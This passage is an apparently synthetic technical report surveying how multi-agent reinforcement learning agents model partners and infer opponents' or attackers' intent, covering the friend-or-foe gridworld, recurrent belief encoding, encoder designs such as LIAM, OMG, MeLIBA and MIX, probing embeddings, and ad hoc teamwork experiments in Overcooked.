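# Modelling partners and inferring attackers' intent in multi-agent reinforcement learning

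## Background: agents that must work out what others want

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it according to what happens. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent usually cannot see the others' goals or the rules they use to choose actions, so it has to infer both from their behaviour. This is usually called opponent modelling or agent modelling.

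Researchers often call any other agent an "opponent", even a friendly one, which makes it hard to discuss cases where an agent must work out whether another is friendly. This report uses narrower terms. The ego agent is the one whose decisions the designer controls, and every other agent is a co-player. A partner is a co-player that shares the ego agent's goal. An opponent is a co-player whose interests conflict at least partly with the ego agent's. An attacker is an opponent, or a compromised partner, that acts to cause the ego agent or its team a loss.

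### The friend-or-foe environment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of safety tests, includes a very small version of the problem. The test puts an agent in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In the green room, a friend fills the box that it expects the agent to choose. In the red room, a foe fills the box that it thinks the agent is least likely to choose. In the white room, the box to fill is chosen at random. The right behaviour depends on who filled the box. With the friend, the agent should pick either box and stick to it so that the friend can predict its choice, while with the foe it should be unpredictable. In the white room, it only has to find out which box holds the reward more often.

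The friend and the foe both predict the agent's choice by keeping a running estimate of how often it picks each box, giving recent choices more weight. After each choice, the estimate p for each box becomes βp + (1 − β)a, where a is 1 if the agent just picked that box and 0 otherwise. The constant β is between 0 and 1, and a higher β makes older choices lose weight more slowly.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both did well with the friend. With the foe, Rainbow learned to walk into the wall until one of its random exploratory moves carried it left or right. This worked while random moves were common but failed once the training schedule had cut them to one in a hundred. A2C learned a properly random policy and came close to the best achievable score in all three rooms.

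That score needs careful interpretation because the rooms differ in colour and Leike and colleagues trained a fresh agent in each one, so no agent had to tell a friend from a foe. The experiment tested whether one learning algorithm could cope with all three situations, which is easier than having one agent recognise which situation it is in. The agents' networks also had no memory, so the benchmark was the best policy that ignores the past, which against the foe means choosing between the two options with equal probability.

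An agent with memory can do much better. Suppose β is 0.8 and the foe starts with an estimate of 50/50. The agent takes box 1, the estimate moves to 60/40, and the foe puts the next reward in box 2. The agent takes box 2, the estimate moves to 48/52, and the reward goes back to box 1. If it keeps alternating, the agent wins every round after the first, whatever the value of β. Although the foe is hostile, an agent that remembers its last choice and knows how the foe reasons can predict exactly where the next reward will be.

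### The formal setting

The general model for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a standard version, with these parts:

- a set of agents numbered 1 to n, where i will stand for the ego agent and j for a co-player;
- a set of states s, where a state is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next;
- a set of actions for each agent, with a = (a_1, ..., a_n) for the joint action, meaning everyone's actions at one step;
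- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′;
- an observation rule O_i(o_i | s′, a) for each agent, the probability that it observes o_i;
- a reward function R_i(s, a, s′) for each agent, which gives the number that the agent is trying to accumulate;
- a distribution μ(s_0) over starting states.

At each step all agents act, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. An agent's history τ_t is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards it has seen up to time t. Its policy π_i(a_i | τ_t) gives the probability of each action after that history. Agent i's expected return U_i is the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted, and it depends on every agent's policy.

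The reward functions determine how far the agents' interests agree. A game is purely cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, and purely competitive, or zero-sum, if two agents' rewards always add up to zero. Games between these extremes are called general-sum, and in them the same co-player can be worth helping at one moment and guarding against at another. In the friend-or-foe rooms, the hidden part of the state includes the reward's location and the co-player's running estimate of the agent's habits.

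The ego agent normally knows neither a co-player's reward function R_j nor its policy π_j. A co-player's type, written θ_j, is a hidden attribute, such as friendly or hostile, that fixes its rewards or its policy. Its intent is the particular goal or reward function it is pursuing, which only the co-player knows. Intent is narrower than type. Two hostile attackers can be after different targets, so a defender who has established that they are hostile may still have to work out which target each is after. The ego agent's belief is its probability distribution over the possible types or intents given what it has seen, b_t(θ_j) = P(θ_j | τ_t). Bayes' rule gives the update to this belief after each observed action.

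Agents often have unequal knowledge of each other's types. Shen and How (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of a police officer looking for a terrorist in a crowd. The officer has to start with the same belief about every person, while the terrorist knows his own type and everyone else's. An attacker often has this kind of advantage over the ego agent.

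### Why co-players make learning hard

Most single-agent methods assume that the environment answers a given action in a given state with fixed probabilities. With co-players present, those probabilities contain the co-players' policies. In the simple case where everyone sees the state, Murphy writes what the ego agent experiences as

T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) · Π π_j(a_j | s),

where a_−i stands for the actions of all the co-players, the sum runs over every combination of them, and the product runs over every co-player j. So the consequences of the ego agent's own action are an average over what the others might do. If a co-player changes its policy, T_i changes too, even though the underlying rules T have stayed the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

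Co-players change because they are usually learning as well, and they learn partly about how the ego agent behaves. In the red room, a box that gave high rewards stops doing so because the agent has come to prefer it, and the evidence that made the box look good is out of date by the time the agent acts on it. The simplest response is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as noise in the environment and applies an ordinary single-agent algorithm. This sometimes works, but it does not protect against a co-player that is tracking the learner.

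Shen and How contrast hidden goals with ordinary partial observability, such as a noisy sensor or a limited field of view. A sensor has known error rates, so an agent can infer the hidden state from its readings without bias. To infer a co-player's type from its actions, the agent must assume how each type would act, and that assumption may be wrong. According to Shen and How, an agent that updates carefully on a wrong model of its opponents ends up with the best policy for that model, not for the opponents it actually faces.

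### Recurrent networks as memory

A policy that depends on the whole history has an input that grows without limit. A recurrent network avoids this by carrying a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers of fixed length, and updating it at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t).

Here o_t is the agent's input at step t, which in practice usually includes its previous action and often its last reward. Training adjusts f, and the policy takes h_t as input instead of the history.

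Like the state of a recurrent network, an exact belief is updated using only its previous value and the latest observation. A belief over everything hidden is also a sufficient statistic, so an agent that holds it can act as well as one that remembers the entire history. Training a recurrent network to act well therefore favours computing something like a belief, even if the network isn't explicitly trained to do so.

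There is fairly direct evidence that recurrent networks learn to encode beliefs in their hidden states. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained several kinds of recurrent network on problems small enough that the researchers could compute or closely approximate the true belief. In one problem, an agent learns at the near end of a corridor which way to turn at the far end, and has to remember it. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated how many bits of information the hidden state carried about the belief. With a corridor of length 50, this information and the agent's return rose together during training (a correlation of 0.82). No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return, and the best ones had about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable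 Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) also cites several studies that decoded beliefs from hidden states.

These problems contained no co-players. The step to hidden types seems a modest one, since a type that stays fixed is formally just another hidden part of the state, but it is still an extrapolation. There are also several respects in which a hidden state falls short of being a belief:

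- It contains no probabilities that a designer can read off. Someone has to train a second model to extract them.
- It keeps what paid off in training. When Lambrechts and colleagues added hidden variables that had no bearing on reward, the information about them in the hidden state fell as training went on. If the ego agent's training reward never depended on whether a co-player was hostile, the network has probably thrown that evidence away.
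- It is most informative on histories like those the trained policy produces. The more random actions Lambrechts and colleagues mixed in, the less the hidden state revealed about the belief, although it still revealed a good deal.
- It carries no explicit measure of uncertainty, so, as Murphy points out, recurrent policies typically do not plan actions in order to gain information. Such behaviour can emerge when training covers many related tasks.

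Shen and How take the last difficulty as a reason to prefer an explicit belief. They conjecture that it is hard to train one network both to summarise the history and to respond well to it, particularly when the reward signal is noisy because the hidden type varies from episode to episode. However, an explicit belief needs an explicit model of how each type behaves, which brings the risk of bias described above.

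### Best response, equilibrium and two ways of training

A best response is the policy that gets the highest reward against a given set of policies for the other players. If the ego agent knew exactly how its co-players would act, it would only need to compute a best response. In opponent modelling, the agent tries to approximate a best response from incomplete evidence about its co-players.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, which gives each an average return of zero. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A game can also have several equilibria, and the ego agent may know them all without knowing which one its partner intends to play.

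Exploitability is how much more a policy can lose than an equilibrium policy can when the opponent knows the policy being played. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is a best response to an opponent who always plays scissors, but it is also as exploitable as a policy can be. An agent that responds to a good model of one opponent can therefore end up with a policy that the next opponent can easily exploit.

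In self-play, an agent trains against copies of its own policy, so its opponents improve as it does. Murphy notes that self-play provably reaches equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but that in games with hidden information or mixed interests the policies can cycle and remain easy to exploit. Shen and How add that agents that learn together can overfit to one another and do badly with agents they haven't trained with.

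Centralised training with decentralised execution gives the learning algorithm every agent's observations and actions during training, while each policy receives only what its own agent will see in use. This makes opponent modelling much easier, because a simulator can provide a co-player's actions, and even its type, as targets for the ego agent to learn to predict.

### Robust and non-robust opponents

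How useful it is to model an opponent depends on the opponent. In this report, a non-robust opponent is one with regularities that a player who has modelled it can exploit. A robust opponent loses little or nothing to such a player, because it plays near equilibrium, adapts, or conceals its aim. These definitions are specific to this report; in the literature, "robust" more often describes the ego agent.

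The foe in the red room is non-robust, as the alternating agent showed. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much that matters in a simplified version, with +50 for the right box and −50 for the wrong one. A learner with no model of the foe averaged close to −20. One that tracked the foe's recent placements reached 0, the expected score from choosing at random. One that modelled the foe as a learner reacting to the agent's own choices scored around 40, even though the real foe used a simpler rule.

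Gallego and colleagues then replaced the opponent with one that itself reasons about how the agent learns. Both sides ended up choosing each box half the time, and the agent's expected reward was 0. An agent that reasoned one level deeper than this new opponent could exploit it again. An opponent can therefore be robust against one modeller but not against a better one, unless it plays its equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, where no modeller can push its expected reward below the equilibrium value. Modelling can gain a great deal against a non-robust opponent and fail against a robust one, and the ego agent does not know in advance which it faces.

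Building an ego agent involves five jobs, in roughly this order. The designer first needs an encoding that turns a co-player's history into an embedding, a short vector that the ego agent's policy can use. The designer then trains the agent, and the choice of reward and training pool (the co-players the agent meets while it learns) determines whether cooperation results. In use, the agent has to infer whether a particular co-player is hostile and what it wants, often from few observations and sometimes despite deliberate concealment. It then has to decide how far to act on that inference, which may be wrong. Finally, the designer tests the finished agent against co-players from outside the training pool and against opponents trained only to beat it.

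## Turning a co-player's history into an embedding

An encoder is a network that condenses a co-player's past behaviour into an embedding, which the policy receives along with the current observation. During training, a separate encoder can learn from what the co-player saw and did as well as from reward, whereas an ordinary recurrent policy learns what to remember only from reward.

The approach goes back to DRON, which He He, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced in 2016. DRON extended the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action. It kept several sets of estimates, suited to different styles of opponent, and weighted them by what it had observed of the current one. According to *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), DRON could discover distinct opponent strategies in two purely adversarial tasks, but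 it relied on hand-designed features of the opponent's behaviour. DPIQN followed in 2017. Yu, Jiang and Lu explain in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (2024) that DRON and DPIQN both add a network that estimates the opponents' actions, and feed its hidden layer to the Q-network. A recurrent variant, DRPIQN, also carries information over from earlier observations. Later encoders likewise train a network to make a prediction and then use its internal summary.

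### From history to action, step by step

Most later designs follow roughly this procedure:

1. At step t, the encoder receives an input x_t, usually the ego agent's own observation o_t and its previous action a_{t−1}.
2. A recurrent network combines x_t with its previous hidden state h_{t−1} to give a new hidden state h_t.
3. A further layer turns h_t into the embedding z_t.
4. The policy chooses an action from the observation and the embedding together, π(a_t | o_t, z_t).
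5. During training, a second network, the decoder, receives z_t and predicts something about co-player j, such as its action a_t^j. The simulator supplies the right answer, and the error adjusts both the decoder and the encoder.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on reward. Once training is over, the designer discards the decoder.

The input in step 1 determines where the agent can be used. Many encoders need the co-player's own observations and actions, even after training. These are more informative, but they are seldom available outside a simulator, and an attacker has good reason to withhold them. An encoder that receives only local information must infer the co-player's behaviour from its effects on what the ego agent observes. The ego agent's past actions belong in the input because the co-player may be reacting to them.

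For step 2, a common choice is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It computes

u_t = σ(W_u x_t + M_u h_{t−1} + b_u)

q_t = σ(W_q x_t + M_q h_{t−1} + b_q)

ĥ_t = tanh(W_h x_t + M_h (q_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = (1 − u_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + u_t ⊙ ĥ_t.

The matrices W and M and the vectors b are learned during training. The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate q_t controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the proposed new content ĥ_t. The update gate u_t controls how far ĥ_t replaces the old state.

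The update gate allows a long memory. If an entry of u_t stays at 0.01, about 61% of the old value survives 50 steps. At 0.5, only a thousandth survives ten steps. Because the gate depends on the input, it can stay nearly shut during uneventful play and open when the co-player does something revealing. Several of the systems below use the LSTM, an older network that serves the same purpose as the GRU but has three gates and a separate memory cell.

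### LIAM as a base design

LIAM, short for Local Information Agent Modelling, is a good base design because it has all these parts and little else. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht introduced it in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An LSTM encoder receives the ego agent's observations and past actions. The decoder has two outputs: f_o reconstructs the co-player's current observation, and f_π gives a probability for each action the co-player might be taking. Over an episode of N steps, the loss is

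L = (1/N) Σ_t [ (f_o(z_t) − o_t^j)² − log f_π(a_t^j | z_t) ].

The first term is the squared error in the reconstructed observation. The second is large when the decoder gave a low probability to the action the co-player took.

The agent does not need the decoder after training. The decoder's predictions are a function of z_t, so they would give the policy no information that the embedding does not already contain. Without the decoder, the agent also no longer needs the co-player's observations and actions, which served only as training targets.

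Papoudakis and colleagues also stop the policy's learning signal from reaching the encoder. Unlike the reward-trained networks that Lambrechts and colleagues studied, LIAM's encoder is trained to keep whatever helps predict the co-player, whether or not it affects reward during training. This matters if the designer later wants to look for signs of hostility in the embedding.

The tests used three tasks, each with ten fixed co-player policies. The cooperative task was double speaker-listener, where two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour but can see only the other's colour. They send each other messages, and different partners use different codes for the colours. The mixed task was level-based foraging, where agents collect food alone or together depending on the food's level. The competitive task was predator-prey, with the ego agent as the prey.

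In all three tasks, LIAM's average return was closer to that of an encoder with full access to the co-player's trajectory than to that of a recurrent policy with no co-player model. The recurrent policy also had memory, so LIAM's advantage came from the extra training signal. However, the tests used the same co-players as training, and each result averages only five runs.

Papoudakis and colleagues also tried training an encoder to identify which of the fixed policies the agent was paired with. In double speaker-listener, this nearly matched LIAM with ten partners but fell well behind it with 100. LIAM's embeddings captured the partner's observations and messages, which the policy could use even when the partner's exact identity was unclear.

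In one episode, the ego agent's colour was red, but only its partner could see this, so the decoder had to reconstruct the colour as part of the partner's observation. At the start, the decoded values for the three colours were about equal. By step 7, blue had the highest value, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. After about ten message exchanges, the decoded colour changed to red and the agent turned round. Over many episodes, the decoder recovered both the agent's colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

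Removing either of the decoder's two targets, or either of the encoder's two inputs, lowered returns considerably in this task. The worst variant predicted the ego agent's own next observation and action, so it never learned from the partner's data. LIAM also requires that the co-player's actions affect what the ego agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder can only learn an average over the possible co-players.

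### What the embedding should predict

Training an encoder to predict a co-player's next action can work poorly because that action can be a poor guide to what the co-player wants. Yu and colleagues give the example of a co-player walking from (0, 0) to (2, 2) on a grid. Six four-step routes lead there, so its next move can be uncertain even when its destination is clear. Different policies may also pass through the same intermediate states, so an encoder trained to predict destinations is more likely to cope with unseen co-players.

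Their method, OMG, predicts a subgoal, which is an embedding of a state a few steps ahead. Nobody has labelled the co-player's real subgoals, so OMG picks them in hindsight from the H states that followed. Writing g(s) for the embedding of state s, the choice is

g_t = argmax V(s_t, g(s)) or g_t = argmin V(s_t, g(s)), over s in {s_{t+1}, ..., s_{t+H}}.

V is the ego agent's estimate of its future reward, given its current state and the co-player's subgoal. The optimistic version takes the maximum and is meant for cooperative games, while the conservative version takes the minimum and is meant for games with mixed interests.

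So the "subgoal" is the best or worst upcoming state for the ego agent, and the designer must decide in advance which to use. Yu and colleagues tested the choice in StarCraft II battles alongside partners the agent had not trained with. The optimistic version beat every baseline, while the conservative one did about as well as an agent with no co-player model. An agent that doesn't yet know whether a co-player is friendly has no obvious way to choose between them.

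The horizon H also matters. With H = 1, OMG does something close to action prediction, while with H = 10 it may skip important states, and it performed worse. Even after training, the co-player's later path passed through the inferred subgoal less than a fifth of the time, so the embedding can help the policy without reliably predicting where the co-player will go.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose another target, the ego agent's own future reward. An embedding trained on this should keep whatever about the co-player affects the ego agent's prospects and drop the rest. They support the idea with a bound:

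uncertainty about the return ≤ uncertainty about the next H rewards − information in z_t about those rewards + C.

Uncertainty here means entropy, the left-hand side is conditional on o_t and z_t, and C covers everything beyond the horizon. A more informative embedding lowers the bound, although C may still be large. The horizons ranged from 2 to 10 steps. An attacker that behaves like a partner for longer than the horizon produces the same near-term rewards as a partner, so this target alone does little to train the encoder to distinguish them.

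The benefit of modelling an opponent can depend on what the opponent is pursuing. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied two players competing for food on a grid with limited vision. Their encoder produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading, using the food it eventually reached as the training label. Against opponents that only sought food, the encoder raised the agent's score by 0.3 to 0.6 items per game when training was stable. Against an opponent that followed the agent around to deny it food, the gain was 0.12 with poor visibility and 0.02 with good visibility, both within the variation between runs. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that this opponent's target is the agent itself, and the agent already knows its own position.

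### A point or a distribution

LIAM's encoder outputs a single point for each history, whereas a variational encoder outputs a probability distribution, usually as a mean and a variance for each entry of the embedding. During training, the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The loss also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution differs from a reference distribution called the prior.

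MeLIBA, which Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, treats this distribution as an approximate belief about the co-player. The belief covers a permanent part m, for the co-player's lasting character, and a changing part m_t, for its current state of mind. The latter might be a running count of how often others have cooperated with it. In simplified form, training maximises

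E_q[log p(future actions of the co-players | m, m_t)] − KL(q(m, m_t | τ_t) ‖ q(m, m_t | τ_{t−1})).

Here q is the encoder's distribution and τ_t is the history. The prior at each step is the belief from the previous step, so the objective penalizes the encoder for changing its belief unless the change improves its predictions.

MeLIBA gives the policy the parameters of the distribution, whereas some earlier work gave it a random draw from the distribution. If the evidence leaves friend and foe equally likely, a draw may make the co-player look clearly like one or the other. With the whole distribution, the policy can learn to respond to the uncertainty, perhaps by testing the co-player before trusting it. Zintgraf and colleagues report that MeLIBA did better than methods that use draws and than recurrent policies with no explicit model. However, MeLIBA assumes that the ego agent sees the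 full state and everyone's actions.

Other evidence on variational encoders is mixed. Papoudakis and colleagues built a variational LIAM, which did worse than the ordinary one in double speaker-listener. They thought the KL term was too restrictive, but loosening it in two ways brought no important benefit. However, their variational LIAM gave the policy only the mean, so it did not test the advantage Zintgraf and colleagues claim. In foraging, Yu and colleagues found that a variational encoder inferred subgoals better than an ordinary supervised one. Their explanation is that one history can lead to several different subgoals when opponents vary, which makes a single answer hard to learn. A distribution therefore seems most useful when the target is ambiguous and the policy can see how uncertain the encoder is.

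### Recurrent networks and transformers

A transformer keeps a window of past steps and uses all of it each time, whereas a recurrent network has only its latest hidden state. For each item in the window, the transformer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to weight each item, then takes the weighted average of the values. This makes it easier to pick out one revealing moment from long ago, but computation grows with the window, and anything outside the window is lost.

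*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaces LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer. It takes the ego agent's previous reward, previous action and current observation as separate inputs, and its decoder has much the same targets as LIAM's. Wallace and colleagues compared the two in predator-prey, cooperative navigation, level-based foraging and Overcooked, a shared-kitchen game. TransAM matched or exceeded a baseline that could see the co-players' observations and actions, but LIAM performed similarly. This suggests that the choice of network matters less than the choice of training target.

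The same experiments show that better predictions don't necessarily mean better play, so a designer who selects an encoder by its prediction accuracy may well pick the wrong one. A transformer trained to imitate co-players and tell them apart predicted their actions at least as well as TransAM in three of the four tasks, but had the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than that transformer but had much higher returns. In cooperative navigation, averaging TransAM's embeddings over the whole window cut action-prediction accuracy from 86% to 62% but lowered the return only from −48.8 to −49.4.

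### Conditioning the policy or searching ahead

In all these designs, the policy takes in the embedding and responds in a single pass. An agent can instead predict the co-player's moves explicitly and use those predictions to look ahead before each decision. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing et al., 2024) does this with a method called OMIS. OMIS trains a transformer with three parts: an actor that learns best responses to various opponents, an imitator that predicts the opponent's actions, and a critic that estimates the value of states. During play, the agent simulates possible continuations, using the imitator to supply the opponent's moves and the critic to estimate the value of the states reached, and adjusts the actor's choice accordingly.

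Jing et al. prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that the search improves on the actor's policy. They also report that OMIS adapts more effectively and stably than other approaches to unknown opponents that change over time. However, OMIS needs a model of the environment to simulate and extra computation at each decision. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues point out that it also needs access to the opponents' trajectories during deployment. Search also makes the agent more dependent on the imitator. If the imitator predicts the wrong moves, looking further ahead may only improve the agent's plan against moves the opponent won't make.

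### MIX: letting the task choose the target

No single prediction target works best everywhere, so Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues built MIX to learn from four at once. It has four LSTM encoders, each of which receives the ego agent's observation and previous action. One encoder learns to predict the co-player's action, another the co-player's current observation, a third the joint state a step or two ahead, and the fourth the ego agent's future reward. Each encoder has its own decoder, which the designer discards after training.

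The first three use squared error. The reward encoder has a contrastive loss, which turns prediction into a matching task. Let R_t be the sum of the ego agent's rewards over the next H steps. For each moment t in a training batch, the loss is

L_t = −log [ exp(d(z_t) · l(R_t) / κ) / Σ_k exp(d(z_t) · l(R_k) / κ) ].

The decoder d and the layer l turn the embedding and the reward sum into vectors of the same length, and κ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The sum over k includes every moment in the batch. The loss is small when z_t matches the reward that followed it better than it matches the rewards from other moments.

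A gating layer then combines the four embeddings. After bringing each one to a common length and scale, as e_t^k for encoder k, it computes

[w^1, ..., w^4] = softmax(G([e_t^1, ..., e_t^4]))

z_t = Σ_k w^k ⊙ e_t^k,

where G is a learned layer. The softmax makes the four weights for each entry of the embedding positive and makes them add up to 1. One entry might draw mostly on the reward encoder while its neighbour draws mostly on the observation encoder. The gating layer learns from the policy's reward, but that signal stops before it reaches the encoders.

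The tests covered four environments, with results averaged over 5 to 20 runs. All environments except football included both seen co-players (those from the training pool) and unseen ones.

- **Kuhn poker** is a two-player game with three cards, and each episode had 33 to 50 hands. The opponents followed six fixed strategies in training and six others in the unseen test. MIX and LIAM did best in both cases. LIAM's targets, the opponent's current observation and next action, suit a game in which each hand lasts only two or three steps.
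- **Predator-prey** gave the ego agent, as prey, a limited range of vision. MIX had its clearest lead here. When the predators were not trained to differ from one another, OMG did worse than having no model at all. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues blame its attempt to reconstruct the global state from a partial view.
- **Level-based foraging** let the ego agent see the whole grid. OMG matched MIX when the seen co-players were fairly alike, and came slightly ahead against the least diverse unseen ones. LIAM struggled.
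- **Google Research Football** put the ego agent against six opponents run by the game's built-in AI. MIX was clearly best. OMG was less competitive than in foraging even though everything was visible, perhaps because the states are much more complex.

Unseen co-players lowered every method's performance and made the results noisier. The gaps between methods generally grew as the co-players became more diverse.

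When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave the policy one encoder's output at a time, each of the four encoders did poorly in at least one environment. The reward encoder was strong in predator-prey and foraging but weak in poker, where the observation and future-state encoders excelled. The action encoder was generally weak but competitive in football. MIX matched or beat the best single encoder in three environments and did slightly worse than the observation encoder in poker.

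The researchers also tested where the advantage came from. Training the reward encoder with squared error worked noticeably worse than training it with the contrastive loss, while predicting the whole sequence of rewards was barely better than predicting their sum. In foraging, MIX beat three simpler designs: one large encoder with all four targets, four encoders whose outputs were joined end to end, and a gate that picked a single encoder at each step. MIX also kept its lead when the researchers matched the number of parameters across methods.

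Even an agent with a full view has something left to infer, because seeing where other agents are does not reveal what policies they follow. When the researchers let the prey see every predator, MIX still beat a policy with no co-player model, although the single-encoder design no longer did.

The extra encoders cost little. These are the times that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues measured in predator-prey on four processor cores:

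| Method | What the encoder learns to predict | Time per step | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No co-player model | Nothing | 1.8 ms | 3.2 hours |
| LIAM | Co-player's observation and action | 2.7 ms | 3.4 hours |
| OMG | A future state | 2.9 ms | 8.5 hours |
| MeLIBA | Co-player's future actions | 3.4 ms | 25.6 hours |
| MIX | All four targets | 5.2 ms | 4.3 hours |

It is clearer that MIX outperforms the other methods than by how much. The researchers tuned the shared learning algorithm on the agent with no co-player model and used the same settings for every method. They acknowledge that tuning it for each method could change the margins. They also had to adapt MeLIBA and OMG to work from local observations in poker and predator-prey, which neither method was designed to do.

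### Checking what an embedding contains

A rising return does not show that an embedding describes the co-player. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from the embedding. The procedure is easy to copy:

1. Freeze the trained encoder and record its embeddings over many episodes, noting which co-player was present in each.
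2. Train a linear classifier on some of the episodes to name the co-player from the embedding. They used 1,600.
3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining episodes, separately for each time step. They held out 400.
4. Repeat everything with an encoder of the same design whose weights are still random.

The random encoder is needed as a control because even an untrained recurrent network mixes past inputs into its hidden state, and a classifier can use what remains of them. Only accuracy above the control's shows that training added information. Both the reward encoder and the combined MIX embedding beat the control in poker, predator-prey and foraging. In poker the control stayed near chance, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from training. The reward encoder's result is more surprising because it was not trained to predict anything about the co-player directly.

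The probe tests only for the property its labels describe. Identifying which of a few familiar policies a co-player follows is different from recognising hostility, and LIAM performed well with embeddings that did not separate cleanly by identity. For an agent that may meet attackers, the labels should be "friendly" and "hostile", and the held-out episodes should include co-players that were absent from the training data of both the encoder and the probe. If the simulator provides true types, a designer can also train a recurrent network to predict them directly.

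The probe also doesn't show that the policy uses what the embedding contains. Petran and Edelkamp checked this by setting their encoder's output to zero after training. On a map with scattered food and poor visibility, where training was stable, the agent's score against its training opponent dropped from 3.33 to 2.23. That was about half an item below the score of an agent that had never had an encoder, so the policy depended on the encoder's output. On a map with dense food and poor visibility, the agent led the one without an encoder by 0.57 items, and zeroing the output only reduced the lead to 0.53. The encoder had helped on that map mainly by making training more stable.

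Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the policy never saw an all-zero map in training, so part of any drop may come from the strange input. Feeding in the output from an episode with a different opponent would be a fairer test. They also found that a policy trained alongside an untrained encoder soon learns to ignore it and rarely learns to use it later, so they trained the encoder on recorded games first.

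Most of these experiments drew co-players from fixed sets of policies that did not learn. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues name this as a limitation of MIX and leave for future work opponents that evolve between episodes. MeLIBA allows co-players to adapt within an episode but assumes that their memory is wiped when it ends. Neither design covers an attacker that studies the ego agent over many encounters. Papoudakis and colleagues also leave for future work agents that try to deceive and exploit the model.

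## Training for cooperation when the goal is shared

LIAM, MIX and similar designs train an encoder with its own loss. This may be unnecessary if the reward depends on knowing the partner, because training on the reward alone might then teach a recurrent policy to remember the relevant information about the partner.

Researchers have mostly studied this question in ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines this as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The designer controls one agent, its partners follow hand-written rules or trained policies that no longer change, and all the agents share a goal. Partners may be slow, error-prone or inflexible, but none hides its ability or works against the team.

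Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JaxAHT*, divide the work into three stages: building a training pool, training the ego agent with partners from it, and testing the agent with unseen partners. A low return in testing could mean a poor ego agent or just a weak partner. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the return by what a best response would earn with the same partner:

score = U(π_i, π_j) / U(BR(π_j), π_j).

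The denominator is an estimate, usually obtained by training a new agent with that one partner. Some ego agents trained with a whole pool of partners beat this estimate, so it can be too low, which makes the score too high.

### A plain recurrent agent in Overcooked

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether an agent learns about its partners without a dedicated module. Their ego agent was a GRU with 128 hidden units, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It played Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. The agent got no reward for predicting its partner, but for the first 5 million training steps it also got a shrinking bonus for useful actions, such as putting onions in the pot.

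The cooking consisted of two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner had a cooldown for each subtask, which was the number of steps between its actions. A partner with cooldowns of 1 and 9 was quick with ingredients but slow at serving. The researchers drew training cooldowns from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} and test cooldowns from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}, so test partners could share cooldowns of 2 or 3 with training partners.

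The ego agent could not see the cooldowns, but it had an extra action that set which subtask its partner worked on. This made the partner's abilities matter, because the right subtask could differ from one partner to another.

The ego agent's speed also mattered. Mon-Williams and colleagues gave it a cooldown of 2 for both subtasks. Faster agents settled on a policy that ignored the partner, while slower ones struggled to learn an effective policy. An agent much more capable than its partners may therefore learn nothing about them.

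In the first experiment, the agent worked in five kitchen layouts with partners it had not trained with. It got higher returns than a network without memory and a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving each partner the subtask that partner did faster. For each design and layout, the researchers trained five agents and kept the one with the highest return, so a designer who trains only once may get a worse agent.

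### Swapping the partner mid-episode

An agent could do well in that experiment by judging its partner early and never reconsidering. In the second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues therefore changed the partner at step 300 of a 600-step episode, without resetting the agent's memory. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the opposite, so the best division of tasks was reversed.

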